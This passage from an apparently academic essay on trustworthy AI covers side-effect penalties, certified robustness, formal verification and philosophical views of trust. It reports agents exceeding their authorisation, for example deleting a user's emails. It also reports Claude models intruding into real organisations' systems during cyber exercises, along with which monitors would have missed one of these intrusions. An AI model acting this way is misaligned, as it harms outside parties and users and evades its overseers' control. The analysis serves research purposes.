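A smaller example shows what the weight b does. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, simulated a robot that pushes a box to a goal, at a cost of 1 per step and a penalty of 5 for dirtying a rug. Suppose the robot can get there in 8 steps across the rug or in 11 steps around it. With damage weighted by b, the costs are

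across the rug: 8 + 5b

around the rug: 11

The robot takes the detour only if 8 + 5b is greater than 11, that is, if b is greater than 0.6. At b = 0.5 the total for crossing is 10.5, so the robot crosses and dirties the rug. At b = 1 the total is 13, so it takes the detour.

The other common method puts the task first and replaces b with a slack, the largest loss on the task that the designers will accept to reduce side effects. The robot then chooses the least damaging path within that limit. Here the best path for the task takes 8 steps, so the robot goes around the rug only if the slack is at least 3.

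The two methods can produce very different behavior. With a slack of 2, the robot would cross the rug even if the damage were 5,000 instead of 5, but with a slack of 3, it would take the detour to avoid even the slightest damage. Because a slack gives the task priority, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

Somebody has to choose b or the slack, and somebody also chose the 5. Only the product of b and 5 affects the robot's path, so choosing them amounts to a single judgement about how many extra steps a clean rug is worth. The owner of the rug and the person waiting for the box may well disagree about that. Neither measuring the robot nor proving how it behaves when its inputs change can settle the question. Human judgement is therefore already part of the technical definition of an unwanted side effect, even before anyone considers who should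 supervise the system.

### Feedback and changes to the surroundings

If nobody foresaw the damage to the rug, the robot needs to learn about it from a person. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the system starts by assuming it may not change any feature of its surroundings that it is unsure about. If it cannot find a plan that leaves all these features unchanged, it asks a person which ones it may change.

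Alternatively, a person can watch the robot and reject bad actions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tried this in simulation with up to 500 pieces of feedback. When the robot merely stopped taking the rejected actions, it did about as badly as with no feedback, because it often replaced them with others that were just as harmful. It did better when it learned to predict which other actions people would reject. But feedback takes people's time, and it can arrive late or reflect their biases.

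Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose changing the room instead of the robot. A person looks at a few of the robot's planned paths and picks the change with the largest net benefit, which is the reduction in damage minus the cost of the change. In their simulation, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square of rug and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. For a rug of ten squares, the sheet would cost 2 and prevent damage of 5, a net benefit of 3, while removal would have a net benefit of 1. With the sheet in place, the robot can still take its 8-step path. Seeing at most five sample paths was enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's behaviour.

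The city could do something similar by continuing to pay the rent during investigations. The software would flag the same people, but the flags would no longer delay honest tenants' money. A system's unwanted side effects therefore depend on its surroundings as well as its code, and an organisation can sometimes remove them without changing the software.

### Whose objection counts

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could still achieve, so it may miss what other people lose. Klassen and McIlraith at the University of Toronto have therefore studied side effects on others. In one of their group's simulations, a truck driving to a factory leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck reaches its goal on the direct route, but the animals are better off if it also cleans up a few patches of oil.

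The group tried three measures of the damage. The first is the number of goals that become unreachable for the animals. The second is the number of goals the animals would no longer reach by behaving as they do. The third and simplest is the number of features of the world that change, whether the changes are good or bad.

Counting goals requires a list of whose goals matter, which the researchers wrote by hand. If they had left out the beaver, blocking its path would not have counted against a plan. Ranking plans by the count also implies a standard of fairness. A plan that blocks both of the raccoon's goals would rank above one that blocks three of the beaver's ten, even though the raccoon would have no goals left.

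For the city, the list would certainly include honest tenants, and probably their landlords. It would presumably leave out the applicant with forged payslips, because the software is meant to stop him from getting the benefit. Klassen and colleagues suggest that systems could learn other people's likely goals from data. Data might show what the forger wants, but not whether his objection should count.

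### What users tolerate

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also asked people how they felt about mild side effects. They recruited 500 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 people over the age of 30, because earlier research suggested that older people are less likely to game surveys. After discarding incomplete answers and any completed in under a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each of two surveys.

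One survey was about a household robot that, for example, sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was about a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes or brakes hard at stop signs.

| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% for bumps; 57.22% for hard braking |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
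| Tolerance of 3 or higher | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust might suffer if the effects persisted | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Willing to change the surroundings or add equipment | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Of those willing, would pay for it | 64.39%, for a $10 protective sheet | 62.04%, for a $50 pothole sensor |

Most people would put up with a wet wall, but almost a quarter would not. The definition does not specify how many people must object for an effect to count as unwanted. The household robot fails the reduction claim's test if one objection is enough, but passes if a majority has to object. The trust figures also suggest that persistence matters, since about a third of the household sample said their trust might decline only if nobody fixed the problem over time.

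The survey has limits. Participants reacted to descriptions of side effects rather than experiencing them. All were online workers over 30, and with 180 responses, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way on the 76.66%. More importantly, respondents answered as the robot's user or the car's passenger, who also get the benefits. People who get only the side effects, such as a pedestrian splashed by the car, may be less tolerant.

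### Side effects of language-model agents

AI agents built on language models now send emails, edit calendars and rewrite files, so their side effects no longer occur only in simulations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks (2,211 runs). It defines collateral damage as the changes an agent makes that the user did not authorise, excluding a few routine bookkeeping changes. This definition has the same form as Klassen and colleagues', but uses the user's authorisation instead of the goal to determine which changes don't count.

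The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. About half of the affected runs had effects visible outside the workspace, such as an email to an external recipient. Models that were about equally good at the task had very different rates of collateral damage. GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 88.1% of runs and had a collateral damage rate of 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 achieved it in 87.6% and had a rate of 23.9%.

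Much of the total comes from ambiguous requests. If a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and there are two with that subject, the agent should ask which one the user means. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of such cases, despite an explicit instruction to ask. On unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The rate of side effects therefore depends partly on how strictly one reads an instruction. Three human annotators agreed that the agent should have asked in 10 of 13 tasks labelled ambiguous in the benchmark, but they reached no majority on some of the changes they reviewed.

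Requiring agents to get confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of goals the agents completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An office that adopts this policy is in effect choosing a slack, meaning how much task performance it will give up to reduce side effects.

Agents do much worse on harder tests. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 150 tasks, each with one test for success and another for a specific harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent satisfies this by emptying the source file, which the user did not ask it to change. Four leading agents completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 44.7%.

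These figures show that an agent's success at a task is very poor evidence that it caused no side effects. They do not show that coding agents cause harm in most of their ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues built the tasks by rewording requests until weaker models caused damage, then selected the best examples. Three annotators judged whether such tasks were valid, including whether the harm was outside what the user would expect, and reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

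People can also object when nothing of value has been lost. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself, and although they are only promotions, she never gave it permission. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action was directly harmful and 20.8% when it was not. Counting only harmful outcomes would miss the second group, though the user might well want to know about it.

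Overall, agents exceeded their authorisation about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing did so less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and the agents may have consulted users more often on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway.

Other AI systems are not yet good at recognising side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) asked AI judges to classify the mistakes of agents that had carried out long computer tasks. The best judge correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects. It may have noticed a problem in some of the remaining 75.9% but given it the wrong label. Even so, an organisation that relied on such a judge to count side effects would greatly undercount them.

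### When the test reached the real world

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises with fictional targets. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The intrusions were clear and serious unwanted side effects, because entering outsiders' systems was not part of the goal and those outsiders had good reason to object.

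The standard explanation accounts for part of what happened. The models had a false description of their surroundings, and their instructions did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It withdrew that account after a longer investigation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model discounts evidence that its surroundings are real, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

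Part of the evidence comes from tests in which Anthropic reran the models from points within the original incidents and changed the information they had. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Saisubramanian and colleagues' explanation, that side effects come from what an agent's model leaves out, does not fit an agent that has the relevant information and carries on.

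Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to conceal what they did. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

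Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since tried several kinds of monitor on the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this type of behaviour. Others, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and they classified the harm as simulated too.

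## Mathematical robustness

Mathematical robustness is a proved or measured limit on how much a system's output changes when its input or surroundings change. Such a limit would help an organisation that relies on tests know in advance how much a change in conditions can matter. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests were a poor guide to what its models did once an exercise accidentally gave them internet access.

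### Three kinds of change

Some changes to the input are small and accidental. A tenant types her income as €1,480 instead of €1,488, or a scanner blurs her payslip, and the hypothetical city would want the same result either way. Other changes bring in new kinds of data. If the city's screening software was trained on records of people with monthly salaries, it may do badly when delivery riders paid per trip start to apply. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for a change that will fool the system, for example by altering a payslip repeatedly until the software accepts it.

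Good results on one kind of change are weak evidence about the others. Random errors rarely hit a classifier's weakest point, but an attacker looks for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually take an image that a neural network classifies correctly and cause the network to misclassify it with a change too small for people to see. Researchers had proposed many defences that seemed to work, but stronger attacks broke most of them, so some researchers wanted proofs of robustness.

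### Robustness, accuracy, reliability and safety

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness and accuracy as a single requirement to sustain a model's performance even in unexpected circumstances. But a system can have one without the other. Software that flagged every application would be useless, yet it would be perfectly robust because no change to an application would alter the result.

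Reliability in the textbook sense assumes given conditions, while robustness concerns what happens when the conditions change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly and count robustness as one part of it. They measure an agent's robustness to rewording as

accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on the original requests

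with a maximum of 1. An agent that completes 90% of tasks as first worded and 72% after rewording scores 0.8. One that completes 40% both times scores a perfect 1, although most users would prefer the first agent. Their measure of consistency has the same feature. If p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1 and an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

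They define safety narrowly, by how often an agent breaks set constraints and how much harm results. They keep it out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable limit on how easily its answer can change. Let f be any classifier, such as a neural network that sorts images into classes, and let x be an image. The method makes many copies of x and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel. It then runs f on each copy and takes the most common answer. This majority answer defines a new classifier g:

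g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε is the noise

The noise is much larger than the changes an attacker would make, so it tends to drown them out. Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change g can withstand.

Suppose f gives the top class, A, to a share pA of the noisy copies, and the runner-up, B, to a share pB. An attacker adds a change δ, whose length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖, or ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. We know only these two shares about f, so we must assume the worst case, in which the boundary of class A is a flat surface at right angles to δ.

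Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ turn a share back into a number of standard deviations. In the worst case, class A covers everything up to Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from the old centre, and the attack uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them. The same reasoning limits what class B can gain. After the attack,

share of A ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

share of B ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

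Class A is certain to keep its lead if the first bound is above the second. Since Φ always increases, we can compare the expressions inside the brackets:

Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives ‖δ‖ < R, where R is the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For example, let σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No change to this image shorter than 1.16 can alter the majority answer. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could take one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two shares alone.

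The guarantee does not mean that the answer is right. If f mistakes a cat for a dog in 99% of the noisy copies, g will give the wrong answer with a certified radius of 1.16. The guarantee also does not apply to f itself, to other images, or to changes that are large by this measure but look trivial to people. For instance, shifting a detailed photograph a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel.

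pA and pB are also estimates. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even for a classifier that gives every image the same answer, and is therefore perfectly robust, that many copies are enough to certify a radius of only about 4σ.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the value in the first column.

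| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness. The city would also have to decide what difference in euros counts as much as a difference of one child, because its applications contain incomes, rents and numbers of children, and a single distance between two applications requires a common scale.

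### Certificates for language models

Smoothing does not transfer directly to language models, because a little noise can be added to a pixel's brightness but not to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore argues that certificates for text need a different mathematical basis.

SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examined two types of attack and found that their success rates fell exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not drop abruptly to zero. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more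 characters have changed. This is more realistic, but the value of ε comes from data on known attacks, and a new attack may succeed more often.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends certification to models that take both images and text. Because these models write free-form answers, the method first sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certifies that the class will not change. The certificate covers only changes to the image, so an attacker could still reword the text. Computing time is another obstacle, since smoothing normally needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input and large models are slow to produce even one answer.

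These certificates cover a single answer or action. An agent that reads emails, calls tools and edits files takes many steps, and each step can change what it reads next. Most of the evidence about agents therefore comes from measurements rather than proofs.

### Formal verification and its limits

For very simple software, formal verification takes only school geometry. Suppose the city's software compares an application with the city's records. Let u be the discrepancy in income and v the discrepancy in rent, both in hundreds of euros, and suppose it flags an application if

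3u + 4v > 10

A tenant with a discrepancy of €100 in each has a score of 7. Her distance from the threshold is (10 − 7)/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6, so no combined change smaller than €60 can get her flagged. The worst change of that length adds €36 to one discrepancy and €48 to the other, which brings her score to exactly 10.

Neural networks have much more complicated boundaries. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that methods that could determine whether a harmful change existed had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Other methods worked on larger networks but sometimes failed to certify an input that was robust.

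Even a perfect proof covers only the specification and the model of the world behind it. If the city's income record is last year's tax return, a cleaner who lost half her hours in January may honestly report €600 a month less than the record shows. The software then gives her a score of at least 18 and flags her. The proof is still correct, because it is about the numbers in the software and doesn't require the record to be up to date. The proof also doesn't cover side effects that the specification leaves out, such as late rent.

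### When proofs become cheap

AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, a task that people had expected to take years. Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that, in a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours at one-seventh of the length. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, the formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents completed it in 24 days and exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that needed resolving.

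Martin's team chose what the 1,000 agents had to prove. It gave them the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements and the definitions these used, along with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Somebody also has to check that such statements mean what people think they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

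Longer statements are harder to check. Axiom's theorem depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. In another batch of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated one, since fixed, that let a bogus proof pass as checked. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything in a hurry could do lasting damage.

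Mathematicians can check their definitions in ways that the city cannot. If Axiom's definitions were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and the agents could not have proved it, so Xena considers the proof the best evidence for the definitions. Anthropic could also compare its statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. But a proof would not expose a bad rule for flagging tenants, because the rule is not false and a computer can easily prove that software follows it. No library contains the correct definition of a suspicious application, so the city has nothing to compare its own definition with.

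Specification therefore seems to be the harder part, at least for systems that make decisions about people. The difficulty is mainly in reviewing specifications. AI can draft them, and Axiom's definitions come from an AI-generated library, but people still have to read the draft, understand it and agree that it describes what they want. Making proofs easier to produce will not make a fragile system robust, because if a small change alters a flag, there is no valid proof that it doesn't.

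### Measured robustness

When researchers cannot prove that a system is robust, they change the input and count the failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Most models performed well when tools failed or data fields changed order. Rewording requests caused more problems. For example, an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks. The tests did not include deliberate attacks.

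*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Small error rates add up over repeated answers, so a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors were independent.

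Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in four tries, and reviewers had to find the failure surprising, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often models fail at ordinary work. The result does show that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A city that used such a model to read photographs of payslips should test it on several photographs of the same payslip.

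### What a flagged applicant can learn

Suppose the software flags the honest taxi driver with an irregular income, and the city tells her that the flag is robust. She learns that a small mistake probably didn't cause it, so correcting her rent by a few euros will not clear her. If the flag is fragile, and rounding her income differently would have removed it, she has a good argument for asking a caseworker to look again. She needs the robustness result for her own application, because a published average would not show how close she was to the threshold.

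Neither result shows her whether the flag is correct. Most of the flags in the earlier example fell on honest applications, and every one of those flags could be robust. For an honest applicant, a robust mistake may be worse than a fragile one, because it will probably recur every time she applies with the same pattern of income. To contest it, she needs to know which record didn't match her application and whether that record was up to date, and she can't learn either from the certified radius.

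## Whether avoiding side effects is enough

Under the reduction claim, a wrong flag is already a failure at the task, whether the flag is robust or fragile, so the limits of robustness proofs are no reason to reject the claim. A better test is to set out the best argument for the claim and check each premise.

### The argument for the reduction claim

The argument has two premises:

- Premise 1: For a machine, being trustworthy is the same as warranting reliance.
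- Premise 2: A machine warrants reliance to the degree that it does its task without unwanted side effects.

So a machine is trustworthy to the degree that it does its task without unwanted side effects. Under this definition, a minor side effect no longer disqualifies a machine, and anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer can set a threshold.

The argument appeals to engineers because they can measure what it asks for. *Trust in AI* (2022) describes one way to do so. A user writes a "trust contract" that specifies the behaviour she wants, collects evidence of how the model behaves, and estimates

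score = P(the model fulfils the contract, given the evidence)

The city's contract might be that the software will not flag an honest application from a seasonal worker. If the engineers test it on 400 old applications that caseworkers have cleared, and it flags 8, they might put the score for the next such application at about 0.98, without having to look inside the model. But the paper also recommends combining the scores with an analysis of risks and consequences before deciding how much human involvement the AI needs.

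The argument also doesn't require treating machines as persons. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) spend most of *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* on this objection. The objection has little force against someone who uses "trustworthy" to mean only that the machine performs well.

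A less obvious advantage of the reduction claim is that it explains which properties belong on a list of requirements. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, complain that most definitions of trustworthy AI are lists without a rationale. Without one, it is unclear why explainability should be on the list and transparency should not. Under the reduction claim, a property belongs on the list if it helps the system do its task or prevents unwanted side effects.

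### Goodwill and betrayal

Premise 1 conflicts with an influential view of trust. Annette Baier held that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves counting on the other party's goodwill, which is why we can feel betrayed when they let us down. Karen Jones added that we expect the person we trust to be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her".

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies these views to machines. Ryan lists five components of trust: confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive such as goodwill or commitment. AI can satisfy the first three. It has no motive of the right kind, because nothing matters to it, and it cannot betray anyone, because it is not a moral agent we could sensibly blame. Ryan argues that theories that leave out the motive and treat trust as a prediction about performance are really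 theories of reliance. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to treat them well, but he is not trustworthy.

Ryan concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. He also avoids the word "trustworthy" for a practical reason: it diverts responsibility from the people who build and use the machine. If a software fault causes a self-driving car to crash, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car's autonomy.

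If Ryan is right, premise 1 is false, since many machines warrant reliance and none are trustworthy. But a defender of the reduction claim can still drop the word "trustworthy" and say that warranted reliance is all we can ask of a machine, and engineers would run the same tests as before.

Dropping the word creates a problem, however, because on Ryan's view a machine cannot be untrustworthy either. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if only agents can be trusted, we also lose some of our ability to distrust other things. A tenant who said she distrusted the screening software would be making a conceptual mistake, even if it had wrongly flagged her twice. Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes talk of trust in AI but acknowledges that we trust animals and institutions although they are not human, which is another difficulty for critics like Ryan.

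### Functions, commitments and relationships

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, without requiring goodwill. They argue that an artefact has obligations because it has functions, in the sense that a heart should pump blood. A design function comes from the designer's intentions, while an etiological function comes from the history of a kind of thing. For example, cutting is an etiological function of knives because it benefited people, which is part of the reason knives still exist.

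When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Suppose a design flaw prevents a cancer-diagnosis program from recognising the simplest tumours. The program works exactly as designed, but it is less trustworthy than a normal one because such programs exist to recognise tumours. Premise 1 needs a similar correction, so that whether a machine warrants reliance depends on what it ought to do, which may go beyond its specification.

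Kelp and Simion (2024), in a reply to their critics, also address betrayal. The colleague who always brings too much lunch gives you grounds to predict leftovers but no right to them. Kelp and Simion suggest that trust differs from reliance in that we are entitled to what we trust someone to do, whereas we merely predict what we rely on. Since functions create norms, they argue, we can be entitled to things from machines too. On this account, either machines can betray us or trust doesn't require the possibility of betrayal. They find the idea that machines can betray us less strange than Ryan does. It still seems odd to accuse a lift of betrayal when it gets stuck, but we do speak of trusting our own car and distrusting a neighbour's old one, and Ryan has to say that everyone who talks this way is mistaken.

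Other defenders of premise 1 could start from commitments. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) define trust in an AI model as the belief that it will uphold a contract, and they insist that the contract be explicit. The contract need not be about average accuracy. A model might answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the groups are equally large, the model is right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a caseworker can reasonably rely on the model for salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues also like the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer, who is the one promising how the software will perform.

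Like Ryan, Zanotti and colleagues reject premise 1, but for a different reason. Ryan thinks trustworthiness requires something machines cannot have, whereas they think machines can meet its requirements, which go beyond reliability. They treat trust in AI and trust in people as two notions with a common core. Both build on reliability, add an ethical element, and offer some assurance to someone who is vulnerable. For AI, the ethical element includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

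The main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs match or outperform doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and often no one can reconstruct how they reached a diagnosis. The worse results on dark skin are compatible with the claim that trustworthiness reduces to performance and its effects, because a program that misses cancers in dark-skinned patients is failing at its task for those patients. The opacity is harder to reconcile with that claim. If it matters even when every diagnosis is right, then trustworthiness depends on something else as well.

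Durán and Pozzi divide the debate in a similar way. The first part concerns what justifies relying on a system's output. Some philosophers appeal to transparency, and others to computational reliabilism, a theory of the reliability conditions under which an algorithm's output is trustworthy. The second part concerns the extra factor that separates trust from reliance. Accepting Premise 1 means assuming that this second part can be ignored for machines.

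Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, think this is unlikely to work. They argue that trustworthiness is a relation between people, not a property that a system gains by complying with standards. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person, and they recommend long-term collaboration with the communities that an AI system will affect. They also describe mistrust as a legitimate response to structural injustice, even if a system complies with every principle.

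Part of this is about trust, which does grow and fade in relationships, rather than trustworthiness. But the facts that justify trust may include past conduct. If the city had wrongly accused people in one neighbourhood for ten years and then bought accurate software, residents would still have good reason to be cautious, mainly about the city, and no test of the software could remove that reason.

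### The people behind the machine

This suggests a third option, in which the machine is merely reliable and trustworthiness belongs to the people and institutions behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes trust in AI as a metaphor for trust in those who design or use it. Ryan also accepts this kind of trust. He says people on eBay rely on the website and trust the company.

The Open Knowledge Foundation, which works on open data and algorithmic accountability, compares AI with aviation. Engineers and regulators speak of a plane's safety and compliance, and nobody calls it "trustworthy". Passengers trust planes because of pilot training, safety standards and the oversight of aircraft design. Aviation authorities normally accept a plane that the US regulator has approved. After the Boeing 737 MAX scandal, authorities around the world wanted to certify the plane themselves because they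 no longer trusted the US regulator's oversight.

A variant of this option includes the machine. In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song argued that trustworthy AI requires a network of reliable technology, trustworthy people and trustworthy institutions. In *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), Song, Savulescu and Dunn divide this network into the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the surrounding legal and social system. They ask whether a technically reliable system can be trustworthy if its developers take no responsibility towards users and no institution holds them to account. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2026), Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues also place trustworthiness in a network where people still play a fundamental role.

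Kelp and Simion object that checking the parts is not enough, because a network can treat a group unjustly even when every machine in it is reliable and every person means well. For example, the city might have more fraud records about one district because inspectors used to visit it more often. Even if the software processed those records faultlessly and the caseworkers were kind, people in that district would still face more investigations.

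Premise 1 is still acceptable if "machine" means only the software. But the city wants to know whether to trust a system in use, including its officials, records and appeals procedure. The more "system" includes, the less plausible it is that being trustworthy means only warranting reliance.

### Four cases against premise 2

Suppose we accept premise 1 anyway. Does a machine warrant reliance to the degree that it does its task without unwanted side effects?

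#### A wrongful purpose

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, gives the example of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching and which has disproportionately recommended conspiracy theories. If trustworthiness means fulfilling one's function, the recommender could be maximally trustworthy, which Carter finds unacceptable. Kelp and Simion reply that it is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. They consider the conspiracy theories a reason to use the recommender cautiously or not at all, but irrelevant to its trustworthiness.

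The reduction claim works better here than the theory of functions. Spreading conspiracy theories was not part of the goal, so it is a side effect, and many people object to it. The claim works less well when the harm is the goal. Suppose the city wants fewer migrants to claim the benefit and buys software that reliably delays their applications. The delays are the software's task, so they cannot be side effects, and the software still meets the claim's standard for trustworthiness.

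Worse, the result depends on which goal the city admits to. If it says the goal is to find fraud, the delays fall outside that goal and the software counts as untrustworthy. The same software with the same effects would count as trustworthy if the city openly said its goal was to deter migrants. Officials should not be able to make software count as trustworthy by admitting to a wrongful aim.

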